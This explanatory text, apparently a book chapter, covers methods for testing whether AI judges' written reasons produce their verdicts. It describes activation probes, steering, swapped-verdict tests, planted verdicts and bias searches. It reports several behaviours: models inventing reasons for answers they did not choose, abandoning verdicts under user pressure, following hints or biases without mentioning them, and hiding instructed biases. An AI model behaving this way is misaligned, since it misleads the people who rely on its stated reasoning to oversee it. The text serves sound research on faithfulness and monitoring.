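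Counting votes will also miss cases in which a court judge keeps the result but narrows the reasons. Similarly, when an investigator removes an AI judge's main argument, the judge may still choose B, but now because B is better organised. Recording the new rationale as well as the new verdict helps distinguish a judge that finds a fresh reason for B after every removal from one that repeats the reason that was removed.

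## Reading the verdict from the model's activations

Timothy Johnson and colleagues found in 2009 that the side that gets more questions from US Supreme Court justices at oral argument is more likely to lose. Someone who counts the questions can often predict the result before the justices vote. But this doesn't show that any justice had already decided, because a justice may ask hard questions to find out whether a side with a weak-looking case has good answers.

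An investigator with access to a model's weights can make a similar prediction with a probe, and the same caution applies.

### How a probe works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an AI judge's verdict can be predicted before the judge writes any reasons. The judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, the investigator records the activations at one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation) just before the reasoning starts. These activations are a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The investigator also records which answer the judge eventually picks.

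The simplest probe takes the average record for the runs that B won and subtracts the average for the runs that A won:

$$w = \bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A.$$

The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new run, the investigator measures how closely its activations *x* point in that direction, and a high score predicts B. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used this kind of probe, fitted on 500 questions and tested on 500 others because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise its training examples.

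Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen run that B won gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run that A won, with ties counting as half. If the B runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the A runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the B run scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. AUC differs from the share of verdicts the probe gets right, and its advantage is that a probe can't raise it by always guessing the more common verdict. If a judge picks A 87 percent of the time, a probe that always predicts A is right 87 percent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

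A high AUC before the reasoning starts shows that the activations contain information correlated with the eventual verdict, but the judge may not have chosen a winner yet. For example, if a judge tends to prefer longer answers, a probe could predict many of its verdicts from length alone, because the activations will reflect the lengths of A and B as soon as the judge has read them.

One way to check for this is to train a second classifier on only the words of the prompt. Mendi and Bent (2026) did this in *Why2Speak* for a model that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, the probe's AUC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the text classifier. The difference is well within the uncertainty, so there was little sign of an early decision. They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. At the same point, the probe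 predicted that version's decision almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997 compared with 0.621 for the text classifier, so probes can find an early decision in this task when there is one.

### Recall questions and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how far a model's activations run ahead of its text. They gave two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, multiple-choice questions with four options. One set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recall. The other, GPQA-Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

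- A probe read the activations for all the text up to that point.
- A forced answer made the model choose an option at once.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or gave "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. On DeepSeek-R1's recall questions, a simple probe that read one position at a time was right only 32 percent of the time, barely above chance. An attention probe, which learns which positions in the text to give more weight, was right 88 percent of the time, averaged over the course of the reasoning. The researchers also trained an attention probe on randomly assigned answers, and it was right 28 percent of the time. This suggests that the successful probe was using information in the activations and hadn't just learned to answer the questions itself.

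On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the hard questions, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this with a gap measure, which compares how fast two methods improve:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average of } \left|\,\text{slope of probe accuracy} - \text{slope of monitor accuracy}\,\right|.$$

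Suppose the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 40 to 95 percent over the reasoning, and the probe's from 85 to 95 percent. The slopes are 0.55 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.45. A large gap means that the probe could usually read the answer before the text revealed it.

| Model and questions | Gap, probe and monitor | Gap, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
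| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap is much larger on recall questions than on hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions is still about half the gap on recall questions, so we can't assume that a model always reasons its way to the answer in the text when a question is hard. The measure also compares only slopes, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a gap of zero.

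The monitor's instructions also favored "N/A" over an early guess, and a monitor instructed to guess more readily might have found the answer sooner. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they don't explain why the gap was so much larger on one set. The probe may also be a problem, because the researchers trained it on recall questions and it was less accurate on the hard ones. But the forced answers, which required no training, show the same contrast.

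Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On the same recall questions, the probe's average accuracy rose from 55 percent for the smallest to 73 percent for the largest, compared with 88 percent for DeepSeek-R1. This fits the earlier finding that models depend less on their written reasoning when they can answer without it. An AI judge may show the same pattern, with a probe able to read its verdict from the start when one response is clearly better, but only later when the two are close.

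### What backtracking reveals

A rationale that contains "wait" or "let me reconsider" makes the verdict seem still open. To check this, Boppana and colleagues picked out the responses in which the probe was at least 90 percent confident in one answer from start to finish. This was true of 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions. They then had the monitor count the steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation.

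The confident responses had 2.0 such steps per 100, and the others had 4.5. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. So changes of course are a sign of real uncertainty, but a weak one, because they also appear in responses where the probe's output stayed steady. Difficult questions could also produce both the unsteady output and the changes of course without either causing the other.

The timing is even less clear. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider shortly after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times. This pattern didn't hold on the hard questions, and the results changed substantially when the researchers altered the size of the jump or the length of the window. An investigator therefore can't use "wait" to determine when a verdict changed.

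In most cases where the probe was confident, the remaining text probably mattered little. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97 percent of the model's accuracy on recall questions and saved 68 percent of the text. But the model can still change its answer after a confident reading, as it did in one of their examples, a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's reading changed too.

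### What the "motivated" label records

The probes so far predict which answer a model will give. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect whether a hint was responsible for it. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and then once for each option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag marking the correct choice, or an answer already filled in on the model's behalf. They sorted the hinted responses into three categories:

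- In a motivated response, the model switches from its own answer to the hinted one.
- In a resistant response, it keeps its own answer although the hint points elsewhere.
- In an aligned response, the hint points to the answer the model gives anyway.

In the expert-label experiment, a judge that picks A when there is no label but B when the label is on B would count as motivated. The models rarely switched to an option the hint didn't favour, which suggests most switches weren't noise. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin also dropped responses that used words such as "hint" or "expert", because a reader could have spotted those cases from the text.

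Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could distinguish motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. After the reasoning, motivated responses are harder to tell from aligned ones, since both end in the hinted answer. On this harder task, the probes beat a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for two models and a smaller one for the third. Even probes applied to activations from before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor, which had the full text.

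The comparison gives the probes an advantage, however. They learned from many labelled examples of the same hints, while the monitor was a small model with only a description of the task. A stronger monitor, or one that had seen examples, might find more in the text.

A more basic problem is that the label "motivated" records only that the model switched its answer, not how it reasoned. The hint conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise give in every motivated response and in no aligned response. A probe could therefore tell the two apart perfectly by detecting this conflict, without detecting any rationalisation.

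Resistant responses make the task harder for such a probe, because they involve the same conflict. But it could still reach AUCs like those before the reasoning. With four options, about 25 of every 100 hints point to the model's own answer. Suppose the model resists *R* of the other 75 hints and gives in to the rest. A probe that detects only conflict always scores motivated responses above aligned ones and ties on resistant ones, so its AUC is

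$$\text{AUC} = \frac{25 + R/2}{25 + R}.$$

This is 0.65 if the model resists 60 hints and 0.81 if it resists 15, which is almost exactly the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin report. Their probes may well detect more than conflict, but these figures don't show that they do. A better test would compare only motivated and resistant responses, because the hint conflicts with the model's own answer in both. Even then, the probe might be detecting that the model was unsure of its own answer and so likely to follow the hint.

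Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify, at different stages of the reasoning, which option the hint had pointed to. For one model, on recall questions with the expert hint, a probe in a middle layer was right 99 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25 percent expected by chance in the middle, then rose to 95 percent at the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

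That is possible, but the hint stays in the prompt, so the model can use it at any point. A probe that reads one position at a time may miss the hinted option in the middle, as the simple probe on DeepSeek-R1 missed most of the answers. The rise at the end does not show that the hint affected the answer, because probes could also recover the hinted option there when the model had rejected it. The U-shaped pattern also comes from one combination of model, question set and hint, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes read help cause the answer.

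### The next name and the final answer

An AI judge typically names both A and B many times in its rationale. Just before it writes "A", its activations must contain the information it needs to write "A", even if the sentence goes on to dismiss that answer. A probe may therefore detect which name comes next, and an investigator may mistake that for the verdict.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with an artificial task in which a model works through a set of rules to find the right candidate. They studied runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but ended up choosing the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the model's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe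 was right in 96.6% of cases (23.4% by chance) and the second in only 22.1% (18.6% by chance). Results for a Llama model were similar, at 86.7% and 24.0%.

The probe could read the final answer mainly when Qwen3.5-4B was about to write it. It was right 18 percent of the time sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39 percent four tokens before, and 86 percent one token before. Two tokens after the answer, its accuracy was 39 percent again. A high score from activations read right before the verdict may therefore mean only that the model is about to write the verdict.

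In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one name with those from just before another. The model then wrote the other name in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent. The activations at that point strongly influenced the next name but apparently had almost no effect on the conclusion.

Han and colleagues also found a counterexample. They gave another model, Qwen3-8B, recall questions and used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They included only positions where the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. At positions before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was still 40 points above its baseline. On the 102 questions that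 the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer 12 percent of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than solving the question itself.

The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and probe, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. The artificial task may simply have required written steps. Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance, so the model may not have had an answer yet. Judging probably falls between the two tasks, and an investigator should check the next name on the judge's own rationales.

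### Changing the activations

Steering tests whether the direction a probe has found has any effect on the answer. While the model writes, the investigator adds a multiple of that direction to its activations,

$$x' = x + \alpha w,$$

where α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which answer the push favours. Cox and colleagues did this with five small models on yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*.

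Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than random steering in every case. Random steering still changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if strong steering makes the model choose at random between two options. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random steering affected less.

Steered models sometimes rationalised their new answers. One model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but after steering it called the sentence plausible and explained that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar result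 for three families of models, which invented reasoning to support whichever option the researchers steered them towards. They did this less often on step-by-step mathematics.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a random sample of 200 steered reasoning texts. Of these, 47 argued validly from a false claim and 40 drew an unsupported conclusion from true ones, but 108, more than half, had both faults. These incoherent texts became more common as the steering got stronger, so part of the effect probably came from general damage to the model's reasoning.

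The steering also stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards writing "yes" or "no" without affecting any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and note that stopping the steering before the answer would help separate the two effects.

Their results also show that an answer a probe can read from the activations may have little causal effect. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe's AUC for the anachronism questions was above 0.9 before the model began reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. The model may depend more on what it writes, or this kind of steering may be too crude to affect it.

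An early answer is not necessarily fixed, either. Cox and colleagues also tested replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five small models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed, misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
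| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach those answers. Yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them. An investigator with only the probe results could not have distinguished these answers from those on social norms, which the probes predicted just as well but which were much harder to overturn.

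### Probes on AI judges

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice or yes/no questions, usually with one correct answer. A model can recall such an answer, but not which of two new essays is better. The speak-or-stay-silent task is closer to a judgment call, and the decision became readable late in that task. Mendi and Bent found that the AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only at the end. However, a modest early signal appeared when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

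*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that probes trained on four AI judges' activations before the verdict predicted whether each judge would change its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The probes also worked on a second set of comparisons without retraining. They could help identify unreliable verdicts without running every pair in both orders. However, they don't show when a judge reached its verdict, and the paper presents the activations only as a predictor of changed verdicts.

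*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) covers 50 judges and eight sets of comparisons. Its probes predicted which answer the reference labels favored, and on most sets they were more accurate than the judges' own verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, a probe agreed with the labels 76 percent of the time and the judges' raw verdicts 63 percent of the time. On JudgeBench, a much harder set, the figures were 55 and 52 percent. So a judge's activations can contain good evidence for one answer while the judge picks the other. If a probe predicts B and the judge then chooses A, the judge may never have decided on B.

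The same paper includes a causal test on 41 judges. Replacing activations could first flip the verdict a little over halfway through the layers, earlier than the layers where a probe could first read it. These layers are stages in a single computation, not points in the written reasoning. Something that determines the verdict can therefore be present before a probe can detect it.

### A checklist for probing a judge

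An investigator who wants to use a probe on the expert-label judge could work through these steps:

1. Split the data by pair. Each pair may appear several times, with the label moved or the answers swapped, and all of its versions should go into either the training set or the test set. Choose the layer without looking at the test set. Train and test on the same kind of prompt as well, because Mendi and Bent's probes dropped to near chance when they moved from short reconstructed conversations to complete ones.
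2. Train control probes on other targets. One should learn randomly shuffled verdicts, to show how well a probe can do by chance. Another should learn which answer the judge will name next. Also train a classifier on the prompt's text alone, to show how much of the verdict is predictable from the answers and the label without the activations.
3. Fix the position of the reading in advance. To test for an early verdict, read the activations before the first word of the reasoning. A reading at the end may only recover what the judge has just written. The probability that the judge assigns to its verdict word has the same problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons first has already committed itself in the text by then, so the verdict word only copies that commitment.
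4. Check that the probe could have found a verdict. Han and colleagues added artificial answer signals of different strengths to the activations and confirmed that their probe could detect them. Without such a check, a failed probe is weak evidence that no verdict was there.
5. Intervene. Steer along the probe's direction during the reasoning, stop before the verdict, and compare the result with equally strong steering in random directions. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats probe results without a successful causal test as suggestive only. The steering method needs a check too. When Han and colleagues steered a model directly at the point where it wrote its answer, none of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from that experiment.
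6. Move the label, then put a factual error into the favoured answer, and read the activations again each time. As with the verdicts themselves, this shows whether the early reading follows the label or the merits.

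## Telling the judge it decided the other way

An investigator who can only talk to an AI judge can still lie to it about its own verdict. If the judge picked B, the investigator might reply, "Great, so you preferred A. What makes A stronger?" The judge may point out the mistake, or it may explain at length why A is better. The investigator keeps the tone calm and pleasant because a reply such as "Are you sure?" signals disagreement, and models often give way to disagreement regardless of the merits.

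### The swapped photographs

The test comes from an experiment on people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent counting those they mentioned in a later interview. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

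Raters who didn't know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the two sets of reasons. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had really chosen, praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) later compared 228 reasons for real choices with 163 for swapped ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of meaning, and found very few differences.

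But people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version in which 41 participants each saw eight swapped pictures. Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time, but picked out 84 percent after the researchers explained the trick. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including those they did not report. Of the ten participants who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway.

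Swaps were probably easier to spot in this version, which had no card trick and gave people five seconds to look, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the original participants kept quiet. But it does show that a person can give reasons for a choice while knowing they never made it.

### Annotators and AI judges

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the test to people and models that compare chatbot responses. Fifty paid annotators each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it, and asked for their reasons. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91 percent went unnoticed, or at least unreported. One annotator, who had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer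 as a planet.

| What the annotator wrote | Swaps (of 200) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0 |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5 |
| Reasons that fit the swapped-in response | 42 | 21.0 |
| Reasons too vague to fit either in particular | 71 | 35.5 |

Only the 42 cases in the third row are clear examples of reasons invented for a rejected response. In the 69 cases in the second row, the annotators may have been writing their real reasons from memory. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close or that some annotators weren't reading carefully.

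Wu then tested fifteen AI judges on 200 pairs of responses. After each judge picked a response and gave reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. A judge could catch the error by rereading its original answer, which was still in the conversation, so rejecting the claim is weak evidence that it has any insight into how it decided.

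In another version, the judges gave only a letter in the first turn. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly for four of the fifteen judges, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six judges still caught nearly every swap. Wu concludes that some judges had been checking the false claim against the reasons they had written. That is plausible, but DeepSeek-R1 could still see its letter, which was enough to contradict the claim. It may have treated the letter as a mistake, or argued for the other response because the user asked it to.

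Wu also tried open pressure, where the user left the judge's choice as it was but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4 percent across thirteen judges, with the other two excluded because of a coding error. So judges that reliably corrected a false statement about their verdict usually abandoned the verdict when the user disagreed with it.

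According to Wu, judges were more likely to accept a false claim about their verdict when their original preference was weak. But Wu calls a preference weak when the judge chose the response that human annotators rejected, and a judge can hold that preference firmly. The judge may have accepted the claim because the other response was better and so easier to defend. Running each comparison 20 times before making the false claim would directly measure how settled the verdict was.

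In the last part of the study, Wu trained two small reward models on human preferences after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16 percent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for one model, and reversing 33 percent did the same for the other. The damage barely showed in the usual accuracy check. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversals concentrated on the closest pairs did much more harm than the same number on clear ones. However, the 91 percent from the annotator experiment is not a rate of wrong labels, because the annotators had already made their real choices before Wu swapped anything.

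### Planting a verdict before the reasons

An investigator can also make it look as if the judge gave a verdict before it has reasoned at all. Some interfaces let the user write the opening of the model's reply, such as "The better answer is A, because", and have the model continue from there. Alternatively, the investigator can edit the conversation record so that the judge seems to have chosen A a turn earlier. Mirtaheri and Belkin's filled-in answer was a hint of this kind.

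The result needs two comparisons. Suppose A wins 30 of 100 runs when the investigator plants nothing, 80 when the record shows A as the judge's own verdict, and 45 when the record credits the same verdict to another judge. Then

$$\text{total effect} = 80 - 30 = 50, \qquad \text{effect of ownership} = 80 - 45 = 35.$$

About 15 of the 50 points come from seeing any verdict for A, and the other 35 from seeing it as the judge's own.

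In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found an ownership effect of this sort in Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model which of two latitudes was right for a city, showed it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then let it change its answer. They left its first answer visible in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others. The model changed its answer 13 percent of the time when the first answer was visible and 33 percent when it was hidden. When the advice opposed the first answer, the figures were 39 and 85 percent.

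The difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. They call this tendency choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, and also found it in GPT-4o and o1-preview. Gemma's first answers contained no reasons, so it can't have been sticking to an argument it had already made.

In a trivial task, however, where Gemma had to pick the even number out of two, the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, and it rejected the planted answer about 75 percent of the time. It changed its own correct answers about 9 percent of the time. A judge is therefore likely to accept a planted verdict most often on close pairs, where it had little reason to prefer either answer.

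A model can also give reasons for a choice that had no reason behind it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model's state was identical too, and no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. Once an answer was in the conversation, the model's later reports matched it about 99 percent of the time.

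The models' explanations also followed whichever option had come up, though Shkolnikov gives no figure for this. In a control condition, the prompt supplied a choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered), and the models repeated that reason. So they could report an earlier reason when the text contained one. In the guessing game there was none, because nothing made one option better than another. A judge that has just read two essays is in a different position, because something in the essays may already have shifted its activations towards B.

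Planted text has its own weakness, because a model may recognise it as something it didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes identified planted text as not its own, and often went back to its usual preference without mentioning the planted text. If a judge drops a planted verdict, the investigator can't be sure whether the judge weighed the answers or distrusted the text. The researchers traced the recognition mainly to mismatches in style, so it should help to have the judge write a case for A in a separate conversation and to plant that instead of handwritten text.

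### What a fluent defence of the other answer shows

If a judge can defend either answer equally well, the quality of its defence says almost nothing about how it decided. Suppose readers find 97 percent of its ordinary rationales convincing, and 95 percent of those it writes for answers it had rejected. Taking the second figure as a guide to how convincing its rationales are when the verdict came first, the evidence from one convincing rationale is

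$$\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{the reasons produced the verdict})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{the verdict came first})} \lesssim \frac{0.97}{0.95} \approx 1.02.$$

A reader who thought it 50 percent likely that the reasons had produced the verdict should now think it at most about 50.5 percent likely.

The same goes for a judge that catches every swap, because the investigator can ask it to argue for A. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Flips?* with seven models and multiple-choice questions. Each model wrote arguments for wrong options on request. In a new conversation, it answered the question correctly and then read one of these arguments, with no hint of who had written it. The models abandoned their correct answers in 17.5 to 97.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. Telling a model that the argument was its own raised the rate by 7 points on average,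 which fits the bias that Kumaran and colleagues found. The arguments were good enough to persuade the models that wrote them, even though the conclusions were false.

If a judge invents reasons for a verdict it didn't give, that doesn't prove its original rationale was made up too. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues suggested that if people's invented reasons look just like their ordinary ones, the ordinary ones may be largely invented as well. In a reply to critics the following year, they were more cautious and described the method as neutral on the question. They would have preferred to find clear differences, because these could have helped to tell true reports from invented ones.

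The stronger conclusion doesn't follow for AI judges either. A lawyer who can argue both sides of a case may still have formed an honest opinion by reading the file, and a judge that defends A on request may have chosen B because it found an arithmetic error in A. To find out, the investigator has to correct the error, or remove any mention of it from the judge's reasoning, and see whether the verdict changes.

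The content of the two rationales is more informative than their fluency. In one of Wu's examples, DeepSeek-V3 first chose B, saying that A was unhelpful and repetitive and that B steered the conversation towards practical steps. After being told, falsely, that it had chosen A, it called A focused and clear and said B went off on a confusing tangent. These descriptions contradict each other, as "thorough" and "padded" did in the reversal test, so at least one was fitted to the verdict. But only the second may have been fitted this way, and the first could accurately describe why the judge chose B.

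Acceptance may also be compliance. The participants who told Grassi and colleagues that they had taken the wrong pictures for part of the experiment were going along with it, and a model trained to be helpful may do the same when a user asks it to explain why A is better. Moore and Haggard, who wrote a commentary on the 2006 paper, suggested warning participants that their choices would sometimes go astray. An investigator can adapt this for an AI judge and add some further checks:

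1. Tell half of the judges' runs in advance that the record of verdicts contains errors and that the judge should correct any it finds.
2. In a separate set of runs, make the false claim and then ask "Which answer did you choose?" before asking for reasons.
3. Include runs in which the user states the verdict correctly, in the same words, to measure how often the judge changes its mind just because someone asks again. Wu's experiment had this control.
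4. After the judge has defended A, ask it to choose between the two answers once more.

If the warning cuts acceptance from 50 to 5 percent, most of the acceptance was probably compliance. If acceptance stays near 50 percent and the judge also names A when asked what it chose, the judge is more likely to have lost track of its verdict. The last question shows whether the judge returns to B, and so was only arguing a case, or now chooses A. A judge that now chooses A may have been persuaded by its own defence of A, which would mean that its written reasons can affect its verdicts even when someone else chose the conclusion.

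## Weighing results that conflict

Running several of these tests on one AI judge will often produce results that seem to disagree. The judge's verdicts may follow the expert label but also respond to the judge's written reasons, or a probe may predict verdicts that turn out to be easy to overturn. Both results can be right, but sometimes one is a false positive or a false negative.

### False alarms

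Forced verdicts raise false alarms on easy pairs, such as the two explanations of the seasons, because a competent judge can pick the better one before it writes any reasoning. Editing the reasoning may not clear the judge of suspicion, because it can ignore a false sentence and still pick the right answer. An honest judge can therefore look conclusion-first on both tests, so the investigator has to change the answers being compared as well as the reasoning.

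The same problem affects a quick measure that Lanham and colleagues used to compare models of different sizes. They measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and took frequent agreement as a sign that the reasoning came after the fact. Suppose a judge is right on 95 of 100 pairs when it gives reasons, and on 95 of the same 100 when it doesn't. Its two verdicts on a pair can differ only if exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen on at most 10 pairs. The verdicts therefore agree on at least 90 of the 100 pairs, however much the reasons contributed.

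Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tried the measure on three families of open models. Weak models also scored as unfaithful, because they picked the same letter whatever the options were. To correct for this, the researchers divided each model's score by how often it kept the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score tracked accuracy closely. R² rose from 0.025 to 0.74, where 1 would mean that accuracy predicted the score perfectly. The researchers concluded that the measure was too crude to use for faithfulness.

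However, the correction produces some of that correlation. A model that knows the answer follows it to its new position, so with four options it keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time, while a model that always picks "A" keeps it every time. Dividing by these rates roughly quadruples the first model's score and leaves the second's unchanged. So 0.74 overstates the evidence, although the example of the judge that is right 95 percent of the time doesn't depend on it.

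Newer measures may avoid this problem but have a different one. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its unfaithfulness scores and correctness. But its score for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty on every dataset and model, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. An investigator using such a score might mostly pick out questions the model was unsure about.

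Chance also causes false alarms. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, repeated their tests three times on the same 100 examples. The results of existing tests varied widely between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time. Testing many cues makes false alarms more likely. If an investigator tests 20 cues that have no effect, each at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

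### Misses

A label test can detect only the cues that someone thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for cues. A language model read 30 sample inputs and proposed details that might affect decisions on job, loan or university applications. The system then added or removed each detail in up to 2,500 applications, using a stricter significance level because it tested many cues. It reported a cue only if the rationales cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

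Across seven models, it found the expected effects of gender and ethnicity, as well as effects that earlier studies of these tasks had not looked for, such as those of Spanish fluency and formal writing. Every unmentioned gender effect favoured women, so an investigator looking only for discrimination against women would have missed them all.

Claude Sonnet 4 received two copies of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, calling the debt an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Over 2,500 applications, it approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. We estimate from the reported significance level that about 355 decisions changed, roughly 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against. If the 131 were noise, a similar number of the 224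 were too, so religion accounts for only about 40 percent of the 224. The model's overall bias is well established, but this pair of opposite decisions could easily be due to chance.

To check whether their system missed biases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The system caught 85 percent of these planted biases. That figure may be too high for biases a model learned in training, and it can't cover cues that the system never proposes.

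Tests of a judge's reasoning can also miss a bias that affects the answer through that reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured this effect by giving models the reasoning from a hinted prompt without the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three tasks, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A judge with this kind of bias could pass every test of its reasoning, and the bias might show only when someone moved the label.

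A judge can also mention a cue and still follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search for unmentioned biases counts such a disclaimer as a mention and drops a cue that is mentioned often enough, so it would miss a judge that repeatedly disclaimed a cue but still followed it. It is unclear whether Grok did this.

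### Whether the tests measure faithfulness at all

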